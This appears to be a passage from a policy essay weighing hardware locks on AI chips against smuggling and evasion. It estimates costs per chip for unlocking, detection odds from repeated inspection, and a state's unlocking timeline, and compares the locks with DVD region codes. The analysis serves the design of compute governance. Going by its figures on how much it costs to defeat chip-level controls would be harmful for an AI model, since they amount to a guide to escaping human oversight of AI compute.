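The secret project that Petrie wants to stop has a budget of $1 billion. If it spent $250 million on 10,000 chips, it would have $750 million left for unlocking them, or $75,000 per chip. The limit would therefore have to cost more than $75,000 per chip to defeat, three times the chip's price. If each chip had 10,000 separate checks and an attacker had to defeat more than half of them, a cost of $15 per check (another invented figure) would bring the total above $75,000.

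Defenders can also make detection more likely by inspecting a cluster repeatedly. If each visit had an independent 10 percent chance of revealing an altered cluster, twenty visits over five years would have about an 88 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9²⁰). The chance of detecting an altered DVD drive stayed close to zero however long the owner kept it.

Because AI chips are so valuable, a lock that is strong by the standards of consumer electronics could be far too weak for them. With the numbers in the table, a defender could protect the DVD drive by raising m above $19, but would have to raise it above $18,000 to protect the cluster with a shared flaw.

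The high value of AI chips also helps the defender in one way, because failed attacks are expensive. If a physical attack ruined half the chips, the attacker would lose a $25,000 chip for each one unlocked, whereas the owner of a DVD drive risked only the price of the drive.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Gomes would judge hardware controls by whether they make evasion meaningfully more expensive and complicated. He compares them to door locks, which do not prevent all burglaries but are still a necessary part of security.

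This is a sensible reply to anyone who rejects every imperfect lock, but it sets the standard too low. RPC-2 also made evasion harder than RPC-1 had, yet it failed to stop owners who thought foreign discs were worth the extra trouble. A bypass has to cost more than it is worth to the owners a government cares about. In the example with a shared flaw, the limit adds $7,100 per chip to the owner's costs but does not change what the owner does.

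Substitutes also limit what a lock can achieve. Suppose the owner could rent equivalent computing power for an extra $10,000 per chip. A bypass would then be worth at most $10,000, so raising its cost from $11,000 to $50,000 would have no effect. The owner would leave the lock in place and do the same work on rented hardware. Something similar may have happened with RPC-2, since many people could watch foreign discs without modifying the drive.

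Gomes describes a similar problem in his paper, which is mainly about open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). He argues that restricting these models may push their users towards places with less supervision, and he accepts that strict rules on chips could likewise push users towards uncontrolled alternatives.

His proposed rules are therefore fairly mild. Chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations and check in regularly. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some abilities but not shut down immediately. Such rules could reduce v, because a company that can do nearly all its normal work under a limit has little to gain from removing it. Ordinary buyers of foreign discs had a much better reason to look for a way around region codes.

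### When higher costs could restrain a state

A state that has signed an agreement could lose a great deal if caught cheating, because its rivals might resume the work they had given up. Even a modest chance of detection could then deter it.

A state that openly uses smuggled chips has no such worry, so pL is close to zero. It may also value the chips far above their market price. If unlocking each chip were worth $100,000 to the state, the cluster that needed separate work on every chip would cost only $25,000 per chip to unlock, or $250 million for 10,000 chips. A large state could easily afford that. If the state had inserted a weakness during manufacture, as Ansari fears, the cost could be much lower.

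Such a state might be short of time and specialists, though. Suppose its laboratories could unlock 20 chips a day, so that 10,000 would take 500 days. Meanwhile, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips it needed. If that number fell by a factor of three each year, the lowest of Barnett's estimates, the state would have enough for the original task after about eight months, when it had unlocked roughly 4,800. That delay could be valuable to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but much less so to one that wants to prevent anyone from ever training that model.
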